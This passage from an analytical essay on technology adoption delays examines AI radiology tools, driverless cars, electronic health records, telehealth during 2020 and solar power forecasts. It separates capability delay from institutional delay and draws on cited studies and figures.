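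Mark Hughes of Brighton Business School reviewed five of the published claims that 70 per cent of organizational change initiatives fail, and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them (*Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, 2011). Earlier that year, in the same journal, Burnes and Jackson had written that there was "substantial evidence" for the figure (*Success and failure in organizational change*, 2011). Hughes later complained that researchers writing in 2021 had cited his paper as a source for the claim that change fails.

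Hughes showed that the failure rate of organizational change is unknown, so it could still be high. Jones and colleagues found that most of their 200 cases counted as successes, even though the stated aim of the literature review in their chapter, *Factors Contributing to Organizational Change Success or Failure*, is to report why over 70 per cent fail. But their cases weren't a random sample of all attempts at change, so they can't establish the failure rate either.

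A single rate may not mean much, because whether a change counts as a success depends on the measure and the date. By August 2013, the Sialkot die had failed at 30 of the 35 firms that received it, but a few months later several of those firms were using it. The Indian mills became more productive and then dropped half of what they had learned.

### Overruns in IT projects

Projects to install computer systems are easier to judge because they have a written budget and a final cost. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier of Oxford University compared the two for 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average project cost 27 per cent more than planned, but for one in six, the average overrun was 200 per cent on cost and almost 70 per cent on schedule.

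If a sixth of the projects overran by 200 per cent, they contribute about 33 points to the average overrun, which is more than the whole 27. The other five sixths must therefore have come in about 8 per cent under budget on average. This is surprising, because the planning fallacy suggests that most projects should run somewhat over. Cost overruns, at least, seem to come mainly from a minority of projects that go very badly wrong.

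Flyvbjerg's later data follow the same pattern. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, puts the average cost overrun for IT projects at 73 per cent. The 18 per cent of projects that went over budget by at least half had an average overrun of 447 per cent, so the rest again came in slightly under budget on average.

About nine in ten of the projects in the 2011 study belonged to public agencies, most of them American, so the figures may not describe private firms as well. They also don't show whether anyone used the finished system. A project can meet its budget and change nothing, just as a firm can be given a free die and not use it. But the worst failures help explain why similar organisations adopt the same technology years apart. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how the clothing company Levi Strauss planned a new computer system for less than $5 million. The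 project went so badly that the company had to take a charge of $192.5 million and couldn't fill orders for a week.

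## Two early forecasts about AI: radiology and driverless cars

The football makers of Sialkot had a cutting die that worked but went months without using it, so the delay was due to the firms. With a new AI system, it is often unclear whether people are slow to use it or it can't yet do what they need.

Capability delay is the time before a system can do a job under real conditions. Institutional delay is the time after that, while organisations, regulators and insurers decide whether and how to use it. The difference matters for the gradualism argument because, if AI improves quickly, capability delay shrinks and only institutional delay is left to hold back the effects. Radiology and driving are good places to look for both, because in the 2010s well-informed people predicted dates by which AI would take over these jobs.

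### Hinton's forecast and the radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most, which set his deadlines at 2021 and 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026). Hinton gave the same two figures in an interview that a reader copied onto a forum at the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2017).

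The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling at the time. Gans now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over image-based diagnosis, from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans other doctors order, which he had no special knowledge of. Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

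| United States | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorised by the regulator, all specialties | about 60 (end of 2016) | 1,614 (September 2026) |
| Average pay of a radiologist | about $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,132 (2022) | 1,241 (2026) |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | about 260 (2016) | 400 (2025) |

The device counts come from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), which tracks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices. The latest pay figure is from AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*, and the earlier one is calculated from Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, so the exact rise is uncertain. The number of training places is from RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*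 (2026), and the Mayo Clinic's growth is from Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). Growth relative to the population has been much smaller. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, or 11.5 for every 100,000 Americans, up from 11.1 in 2010. Employers are trying to hire more radiologists. Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* describes an analysis of 4,333 job listings from the first quarter of 2026, roughly one for every nine radiologists, though job boards may list some posts twice.

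The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, and the population is ageing. Both add to the shortage of radiologists, so high pay and open posts don't prove that AI has failed. Without AI the shortage might have been worse. Hinton's advice was still clearly bad, because radiologists take years to train and hospitals would now have far too few if they had stopped training them in 2016. Society can therefore do harm by responding to AI too early as well as too late.

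### How much hospitals use the tools

The number of authorised devices measures deployment but is a poor guide to adoption. Estimates of adoption vary widely. Fortune (2024) cited an estimate that 2 per cent of radiology practices used AI, while another investigation that year, cited by Works in Progress, found that 48 per cent of radiologists used it at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 per cent of those who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

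More recently, AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that 66 per cent of nearly 23,000 physicians surveyed use AI every day or every week, with radiologists among the heaviest users. That probably includes chatbots and note-taking software as well as tools that read scans. The survey figures are too inconsistent to support a more precise estimate, but in 2026 many radiologists probably have some AI and few use it on most of their scans.

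### A narrow tool and a broad job

Most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 per cent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. A single tool can still be very useful for the images it is designed for. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic helped develop one that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

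AI radiology tools are covering more findings. In November 2026 Qure.ai announced a cleared product that covers ten findings in lung nodule assessment (*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*, 2026). The company's products together cover just over 40 findings, still a much narrower range than that of a radiologist, who looks at a scan without being told what to look for.

A model's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from hospitals where it was not trained, because hospitals use different scanners and record data differently. Developers also tend to train models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already find easy. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the staples show up as bright streaks.

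Hospitals have little published evidence about this problem. Of the devices authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 devices that found registered prospective trials for 34 and tests of outcomes such as death or readmission for three. Each hospital therefore has to check a tool on its own patients, and it is sensible to hesitate to use the tool before then.

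### Approval, liability and payment

The FDA has not been slow to authorise tools that assist radiologists. It authorised 335 AI devices in 2025 alone. Of the 1,614 authorised devices, 1,553 went through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and usually needs no new clinical trial.

Software that works without a doctor must meet a much stricter standard for approval, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Its maker has to show that it will reject any image it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few such products, examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with that damage, requires two photographs of a set resolution, and refers the patient to a specialist if the quality is poor. The need for approval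 therefore slows the step that would replace a radiologist, but has had much less effect on the steps before it.

Many malpractice insurance contracts now cover a diagnosis only if a licensed physician has reviewed it, since one faulty program could produce many claims at once. The maker of IDx-DR got around this problem by agreeing to pay for damages its software causes when clinics use it as directed, but most hospitals have no such promise. Radiologists who remain responsible for errors will probably keep checking every AI result, and Euronews (2024) reported that this is likely to eliminate much of the expected saving in work.

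Payment rules can slow adoption, but they can also speed it up, as they did in mammography. In 1998 the FDA approved early software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying radiologists an extra $7 per screening for using it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms.

Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. The seven clinics that had introduced the software carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. American radiologists had adopted the software within about a decade even though it didn't work, so it is hard to argue that they are naturally resistant to computers. This experience also gave them a reasonable basis for their later caution.

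### What happens when radiologists work with AI

A 2004 trial suggests one reason the early software disappointed. Twenty breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts, and a second group read the same films without them. The first group found barely half of the cancers, while the second found 68 per cent. The gap was largest for cancers the computer had missed, probably because readers took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

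Modern AI is much better, but radiologists don't automatically benefit from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 180 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, even though both were based on the same image. They also took longer when they saw the predictions.

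Radiologists in the 2004 trial seem to have trusted the computer too much, and those in the later experiment too little. Neither group could easily tell when the computer was wrong. Doctors have also been ignoring computers for years. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says they dismiss about half of the automatic warnings in electronic records, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*.

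The best evidence that AI can save work comes from a Swedish trial that changed the procedure instead of just showing radiologists another opinion. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest.

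| | Two readers | AI and usually one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 40,024 | 39,996 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |

The new procedure cut the number of readings by 44 per cent and found at least as many cancers. This is strong evidence because the women were randomly assigned to the procedures and the radiologists were treating real patients. But it covers only one type of scan in one country. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

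### Demand that grows as reading gets cheaper

Even an AI that saved radiologists a lot of time might not reduce the number of radiologists. A study of staff at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, talked to other doctors and taught. Suppose r is the share of their time spent on reading and s is the share of reading time that AI saves. If the other work grows in line with the number of scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before once scans have increased by

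1 / (1 − r × s) − 1

If reading scans takes 36 per cent of a radiologist's time (r = 0.36) and AI halves it (s = 0.5), 22 per cent more scans are enough to use up the time saved. The 36 per cent figure is probably too low for the typical radiologist, because the study's total included time spent on teaching, surgical procedures and meals. If reading takes 70 per cent of the time, the number of scans has to grow by 54 per cent to use up the saving.

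Growth of that size has happened before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Doctors treating emergency patients received results in 38 hours instead of 76. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent. Going digital was only part of the cause, because scanners were also getting faster, but doctors order more scans when they get the results sooner.

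AI can also create work directly. Radiologists in Spain told Xataka, in *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, that AI has often increased the demand for reports, and one said that its false alarms risk sending patients for more tests. This growth in demand is good for radiologists, but it is neither capability delay nor institutional delay, because hospitals could use AI on every scan and still hire radiologists.

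### What car makers promised

Forecasts about driverless cars are easier to score, because companies named products and years.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | At the end of 2019, only a small group of testers in Arizona could take driverless rides |
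| BMW, with Intel and Mobileye | July 2016 | Fully self-driving cars in production by 2021 | BMW sold only driver assistance |
| Mark Fields, chief executive of Ford | August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford never produced one, and its self-driving partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | People drove almost all of them |
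| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |

All of these forecasts were too optimistic. The forecasters were predicting the progress of their own projects, which is when the planning fallacy is strongest, and most of them also wanted to impress investors. But the table isn't a random sample, because people remember bold forecasts that failed.

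Others made better forecasts. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. Urmson was also more careful that year. He told an audience in Texas that people had heard the technology was three years away, or thirty, and that both were partly right because it would come to easy places first. A driverless service opened to the public in one such place four and a half years later.

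### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

The US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and none got further than about seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford University team won in just under seven hours. The course had no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic. DARPA added moving cars and traffic rules in 2007. In 2009 Google hired several of the leading engineers to start the project that became Waymo.

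In 2015, a blind man rode alone in one of Google's driverless cars on public roads in Austin, Texas. Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017. It started charging for rides there in December 2018, mostly with an employee in the driver's seat, and opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020. Phoenix has wide roads and little rain, which made it much easier than San Francisco. Waymo got permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023.

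Waymo has grown rapidly since then, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The number doubled roughly every seven months. In September 2026 the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It has since reached 15 metropolitan areas, and UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* describes further growth within five of them.

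Most of this is still in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so driverless cars make well under 0.1% of them.

### Rare situations

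Driving without human help is much harder for a car than handling an ordinary street, because drivers constantly meet situations that are individually rare. Human drivers in the United States kill someone roughly once every 100 million miles. A car that made a fatal mistake in a situation that comes up once every million miles would seem excellent during months of testing, but it would kill people about a hundred times as often as a human driver.

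Engineers can't list in advance every situation a driverless car will face. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, but she was underneath it and it dragged her about 20 feet.

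Waymo's driverless cars still have trouble with unusual traffic conditions. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. The state barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every city but continued rides on city streets, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

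That is a good example of what gradualists hope for. The regulator saw a problem and acted within weeks, before anyone had reported a death. It could act that quickly because a single company runs the cars, needs a permit and can take them off a road by changing its software. This makes the cars easier to monitor and switch off than most other uses of AI.

### Proof of safety

Even a perfectly safe car would have needed a long time to prove it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If cars kill someone at a rate of f deaths per mile, the chance that they drive n miles without a death is about e^(−f × n). To be 95 per cent confident that a new car is no deadlier than that, its maker needs enough death-free miles to bring this chance down to 5 per cent, which gives

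n ≈ 3 / f

Human driving at the time led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. A death during that time would mean many more miles of testing, and showing that the cars were clearly safer than human drivers would take billions of miles. Driving that far required a large fleet, which companies couldn't responsibly run until they had shown that the cars were safe.

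Waymo started small and measured less serious crashes, which happen more often. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million of its driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. In the company's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction was about 90 per cent.

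These results are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but they don't prove that the cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have caused fewer than two deaths in 127 million miles, so even a record of zero could be luck. The 2025 comparison also left out freeways, where Waymo had to stop operating in November 2026.

### How much of each delay was institutional

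For driverless cars, almost all of the 15 years between the desert race and the Phoenix service were spent getting the technology to work. Arizona's governor invited companies to test there in 2015 and imposed few requirements. Waymo had money, permission and willing customers, and still took five more years. Ford and General Motors also had plenty of capital, but gave up. Institutions probably account for less than a tenth of the delay up to 2020. We can be fairly sure of that because, if regulation had been the main obstacle, a driverless service would have appeared quickly wherever the rules were loosest.

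After 2020, it is less clear how much of the delay was institutional. In California, Waymo waited about nine months between getting permission to give the public free driverless rides and getting permission to charge for them throughout San Francisco. It also had to build cars, map cities and learn to handle freeways and bad weather. Institutions have probably caused the smaller part of the delay in the cities Waymo serves.

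The time needed to prove safety is not clearly a technical delay or an institutional one. Waymo's cars may have been safe enough well before anyone could show it, and a more capable system would still have had to drive enough miles to prove its safety. This is the strongest part of the gradualist case for driverless cars, and it is why Narayanan and Kapoor give safety-critical fields so much weight. But a large fleet shortens this delay. On the same assumptions, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months.

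How much of the delay in radiology is institutional depends on the task. No AI system available to hospitals in 2026 can do a radiologist's whole job, so Hinton's broad forecast failed nearly entirely because the technology wasn't capable enough. For single findings, models have matched or beaten radiologists on tests since about 2017, but use has lagged well behind. Some of that lag is institutional, because insurers and regulators require a doctor to sign off even when the software is right. Some is due to the products themselves, which perform poorly in new hospitals and lack trial evidence. The data don't show how much of the lag is institutional, and a quarter or three quarters is as plausible as half.

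Breast screening is the clearest example of institutional delay. The Swedish results have been public since 2023, but many European programmes still use two human readers. Health services have had reasons to wait, including that they needed to know whether the new procedure misses cancers that later appear between screenings. The trial's later results, published in 2026, found that such cancers were no more common with AI, so any further delay will be harder to attribute to the technology.

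General-purpose models may soon provide a better test of how long institutions delay adoption. They could in principle interpret any scan and read the patient's history, which would remove the narrowness that has held AI back in radiology. As of September 2026, according to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper on how it might assess such devices, with more scrutiny for those that act more independently or matter more to a patient's care, as The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The paper has no legal force, and the FDA invited comments until 19 October. If one of these models does well in trials at hospitals that had no part in developing it, any further delay before doctors routinely rely on it will be almost entirely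 due to institutions.

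## Cases of fast adoption: hospital records, telehealth and solar power

American hospitals have been slow to rely on AI that reads scans, but most replaced paper records with electronic ones between 2008 and 2015. In the spring of 2020, American doctors moved a large share of their appointments to video and telephone within about six weeks. Solar power has grown faster than official projections for more than twenty years. All three technologies had existed for decades before their use grew quickly, so these cases help show what can end a long delay.

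### Hospital records and the HITECH Act

An electronic health record holds a patient's history, test results, prescriptions and doctors' notes. A hospital in Mountain View, California, ran an early system in the 1970s. Yet in 2008 only 9.4 per cent of American hospitals had electronic records, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. By 2015 the share had risen to 83.8 per cent.

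In February 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of its economic stimulus. To get money, hospitals and doctors had to install a certified electronic health record system and show that they were making "meaningful use" of it. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes requirements that rose in stages, starting with 15 core objectives for clinicians. From 2015, Medicare paid less to those who did not take part. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* puts hospital participation at 98 per cent and the total paid to hospitals at $21.8 billion, or roughly $5 million each.

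The timing suggests that the money worked, but many hospitals might have switched anyway. Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and a colleague at Harvard compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the payments with 851 that could not. As the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports, adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 after. The estimated effect of HITECH is the difference between these two changes:

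(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8

That is about 8 percentage points a year. A rough calculation suggests that this result changes little if we allow for the eligible hospitals being further along their S-curve, where adoption would have sped up even without the payments. A logistic curve that starts at 9.4 per cent in 2008, rises by 3.2 points a year until 2010 and levels off at 100 per cent would reach about 45 per cent in 2015. The actual figure was 39 points higher, close to the 40 points that 8 points a year would add over five years. The payments therefore seem to have nearly doubled the share of hospitals with electronic records by 2015.

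Hospitals in other countries adopted electronic records without a programme quite like this one, though mostly more slowly. *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* reports a rise from 39.9 to 68.4 per cent of German hospitals between 2007 and 2017, and from 21 to 53 per cent of Japanese public hospitals between 2008 and 2014. Korean hospitals went from 15.1 per cent in 2010 to 58.1 per cent in 2015. That is nearly 9 percentage points a year, close to the American rate of almost 11, although countries differ in what they count as an electronic record.

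### Fast installation, mixed benefits

Hospitals could qualify for the money by carrying out required digital processes, such as collecting certain data and counting secure messages. According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals*, critics called this "check the box" compliance. The payments did much less to spread advanced functions, such as ordering treatment by computer and using the data to guide decisions.

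The evidence on costs and quality of care is mixed. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* reports that most studies found generally positive effects, including fewer deaths, complications and unnecessary tests. But one study found no effect on quality or cost, and another found that costs rose, especially in places with little information technology. In 2005, researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. In 2013, two RAND researchers wrote that the savings had not appeared. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and hospitals' failure to redesign how they provided care.

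Many doctors also complain that the records take up their time. In 2016 Christine Sinsky and colleagues published observations of 57 American doctors, who spent 27 per cent of their office day with patients and 49 per cent on electronic records and desk work. The study didn't compare electronic records with paper ones, which also took time, so it can't show how much of this work the new systems added.

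Hospitals installed a complicated records technology in seven years, even though the industry is large, cautious and heavily regulated. This is evidence against the part of the gradualism argument about slow installation. But the benefits still depended on how hospitals reorganised their work, which the payments sped up much less, and this supports the part about slow reorganisation.

### Telehealth in 2020

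Psychiatrists in Nebraska were treating patients over two-way television in 1959. Congress first authorised Medicare to pay for telehealth, or care at a distance, in 1997, but under narrow conditions. The share of Medicare patients' primary care visits that took place by telehealth rose from 0.1 per cent in February 2020 to 43.5 per cent in April, according to ASPE's *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), an early analysis by the US health department's research office.

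The size of the peak depends on what counts as a visit. Samson, Tarazi and colleagues (2021), in *Medicare Beneficiaries' Use of Telehealth in 2020*, used more complete data and a broader definition of primary care. They counted about 1 million telehealth visits and 3.1 million in-person visits a week in mid-April, a telehealth share of about 24 per cent. The share rose partly because patients were staying away from clinics, where they had made nearly 7 million visits a week before the pandemic.

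In March 2020 the government began suspending most of Medicare's restrictions on telehealth. The table draws on Samson and colleagues, ASPE and KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026). The information on the change in licensing comes from *Primary care telehealth for Medicare recipients growing most in urban areas*, in Becker's Hospital Review.

| Medicare's rules | Before March 2020 | During the emergency |
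|---|---|---|
| Where patients could live | Mostly rural areas | Anywhere |
| Where they had to be for the visit | A clinic or other approved site | Anywhere, including home |
| Equipment | Live video | Telephone allowed for some services |
| Who could provide care | Doctors and certain other professionals | Any professional who could bill Medicare |
| Which patients they could see | Those they had treated in the past three years | New patients too |
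| Services covered | A limited list | 140 more services |
| Payment | Often lower than for an office visit | The same as for a visit in person |
| Privacy | Full enforcement of health privacy law | Relaxed enforcement for video calls |
| Licensing | A licence in the patient's state | Treatment across state lines allowed |

Medicare could waive only its own licensing rule, so a doctor treating patients in another state still needed that state's permission. Many states granted it temporarily.

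In 2020, 92 per cent of the Medicare patients who used telehealth did so from home, which the rules had not previously allowed. Most of the equipment was already there, and doctors needed little training to consult by telephone. Before then, people could easily believe that older patients couldn't manage the technology or that doctors would refuse to practise this way.

The rules were not necessarily the only barrier to telehealth, because the pandemic also gave patients a strong reason to avoid clinics. Local rates of serious illness don't explain much of the change. In Minneapolis and San Francisco, fewer than 5 per 1,000 Medicare patients were hospitalised with COVID-19, yet telehealth accounted for at least 60 per cent of primary care visits in April. In New York, the hospitalisation rate was nearly 60 per 1,000 and the telehealth share was 56.5 per cent. But stay-at-home orders and fear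 of infection affected people in all three cities.

Private insurers had much more freedom than Medicare to cover telehealth before 2020. Yet Fair Health, a non-profit that collects private insurance claims, found that telehealth made up only 0.15 per cent of claims in April 2019. Medicare's restrictions therefore can't explain all of the earlier delay, although private insurers often follow Medicare's lead on payment.

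After the emergency, Medicare's waivers mostly stayed in place, but patients went back to their doctors' offices. This also helps separate the two causes.

| Share using telehealth | Before | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care visits | 0.1% (February 2020) | 43.5% (April 2020) | just under 6% (October 2025) |
| Private insurance claims | 0.15% (April 2019) | 13% (April 2020) | 5.5% (early 2026) |
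| Medicare patients, over a year | 0.3% (2016) | 48% (2020) | 23% (2025) |

*Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure for primary care and covers patients of all ages, while the earlier two figures cover only Medicare. The latest private figure comes from AAPP's *Mental Health Continues To Drive Most Telehealth Claims*. The first number in the last row comes from KFF's *Medicare and Telehealth*, and the others come from CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), which counts only patients who used a service that could have been provided by telehealth.

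In a typical primary care practice, telehealth settled at around 6 or 7 per cent of visits once patients had a free choice. The rest of the surge was a temporary response to the pandemic, and patients who preferred to see a doctor in person went back to doing so as soon as it was safe. Mental health care was the main exception. HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026) reports that telehealth accounted for more than 45 per cent of mental health visits between 2021 and 2023, against 3.3 per cent of other visits. Old rules and habits had been holding back a change that many patients and clinicians there wanted.

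Doctors probably overestimated by a wide margin how much they would use telehealth after the pandemic. In April 2020 about 300 practitioners told the data company IQVIA that 51 per cent of their contact with patients was by telehealth, and that they expected 21 per cent after the pandemic. However, they also put their use before the pandemic at 9 per cent, far above what insurance claims show.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

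The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its projections for solar power have been too low for decades. Solar capacity is measured in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt of panels produces about as much electricity in a year as a large power station running a fifth of the time.

| IEA projection | What the IEA projected | What happened |
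|---|---|---|
| Made in 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW |
| Outlooks of 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| Outlook of 2018, baseline | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | About 135 GW added in 2020 and at least 450 GW in 2024 |

These projections come from Energy Bulletin, Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Greenpeace publishes Unearthed, and pv magazine serves the solar industry, so both had reasons to pick the IEA's least accurate projections. But a peer-reviewed study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 reached much the same conclusion. According to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), the IEA was largely right about total energy demand but underestimated solar even in its most ambitious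 scenarios.

The IEA usually defends its scenarios by saying that they describe what would happen under given policies and are not forecasts. That is fair for a single low figure, since governments kept adding support for solar that the IEA had not assumed, but it doesn't explain why the error persisted. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay about the same. Extrapolating the previous decade's growth would have been far more accurate.

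Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The industry passed that level in 2020.

Falling costs explain much of the error. Engineers have long observed that the price of solar panels falls by about 20 per cent each time the total amount ever installed doubles. In symbols,

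price = P₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−0.32)

Here Q is the total installed so far, and P₀ and Q₀ are the price and total at the start. The world had roughly 1 GW in 2000. If the total had grown only to 18 GW by 2020, this rule would put that year's price at about 39 per cent of its starting level. With 700 GW, the rule gives about 12 per cent. Someone who expected few installations would therefore also have expected expensive panels, and would have taken the high price as further reason to expect few buyers.

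Solar panels are also small and identical. A factory can make millions of them, so manufacturers get a lot of practice. The same panel works on a house or in a desert. As with hybrid corn, the buyer doesn't have to reorganise anything. This is less true once solar supplies a large share of electricity, because grid operators then need storage and new power lines.

Policy started the cycle of rising sales and falling prices. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. This created a market when panels were still far too expensive to compete, and Chinese manufacturers later expanded to supply it. Without those early subsidies, the IEA's projections might have been much more accurate.

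Fitting an S-curve to the data does not always avoid the problem. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard methods put the ceiling too low on average, even when 30 per cent of the curve is visible. He also built a separate forecasting method from the growth histories of 120 technologies. Its median forecast is about 80,000 terawatt-hours of solar electricity a year by 2050, about three times as much as in the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario. But the 90 per cent range runs from 13,000 to 470,000, which is too wide for a government to use in deciding how much solar power to plan for.

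### Which cases people remember

The adoption of solar power looks slow or fast depending on the starting date. It was very slow counted from the solar cell of 1954, and solar still supplied only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. That was nevertheless more than experts had expected.

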